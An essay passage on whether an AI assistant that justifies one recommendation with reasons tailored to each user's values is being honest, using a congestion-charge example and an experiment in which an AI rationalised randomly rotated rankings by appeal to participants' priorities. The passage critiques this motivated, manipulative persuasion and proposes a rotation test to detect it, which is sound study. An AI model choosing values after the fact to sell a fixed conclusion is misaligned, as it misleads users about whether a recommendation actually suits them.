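The hardest case is an assistant that gives everybody the same recommendation but explains it with different true reasons, chosen to fit each user's values. It tells one user that a congestion charge would clean the air, and another, who thinks people should pay their own way, that drivers would finally pay for the road space they take up.

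One defense of adapting an answer to a user's values is that the standard answer isn't neutral either. If it justifies the charge by clean air and the burden on the poor, it already suits people who care about those things, and everyone else has to work out why the charge might matter to them. A user who believes in personal responsibility might reject the charge only because nobody pointed out how it connects to that value, and pointing this out gives her a real reason she had missed. Good doctors do something similar when they tell a pianist what an operation would do to her hands, and it would be strange to require them to tell a marathon runner the same thing.

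A critic can accept all of this but object that the doctor considers the pianist's hands before deciding what to recommend, while the assistant decides first and then picks whichever of the user's values supports its decision. Rahman and colleagues' experiment is an extreme example. Their software chose each ranking by rotation, regardless of who the participant was, and the AI then connected that ranking to her life and priorities. If the rotation had produced the reverse order, the AI would have had to connect that order to the same priorities.

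A user who hears that a recommendation suits her values will naturally take this as evidence that it does. But if the assistant would say so whether or not it was true, she has learned nothing about whether the recommendation suits her, like a patient who hears a survival rate from someone promoting the treatment. She can't tell from a single conversation whether the assistant says this only when it is true.

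The critic can add that an assistant talks to far more people than a doctor does, and to each of them in private. If it gives a million people different reasons for one policy, few of them will know that they never agreed on its purpose, and their positions may drift once the council amends the policy.

The critic is right that this is more than presentation, because a value that supports the charge is a consideration, and the assistant has given it to one user but not another. But the pianist's case shows that giving people different considerations isn't always wrong. If a user asks how she should vote, given what she cares about, the recommendation may depend on her values. The assistant can make this explicit by telling her that she has reason to vote yes if she cares most about people paying their way, and no if she cares most about low-paid commuters.

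When a user asks what the city should do, the assistant can give the same core answer it gives everyone and then add a reason that fits the user's values, clearly marked as an addition. It should use values the user has stated, since Reinero and colleagues' experiments suggest that guesses based on the user's politics will often be wrong. It should also say when a value counts against its recommendation or leads to a different version of it, as personal responsibility does when the city considers a discount for low-income drivers.

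A developer could test whether an assistant does this honestly by using the rotation from the stock experiment. The developer would keep the user and her values the same, and have the assistant recommend the charge in half of the conversations and reject it in the other half. If the assistant says about equally often in both halves that her values support its recommendation, users have no reason to believe that claim.
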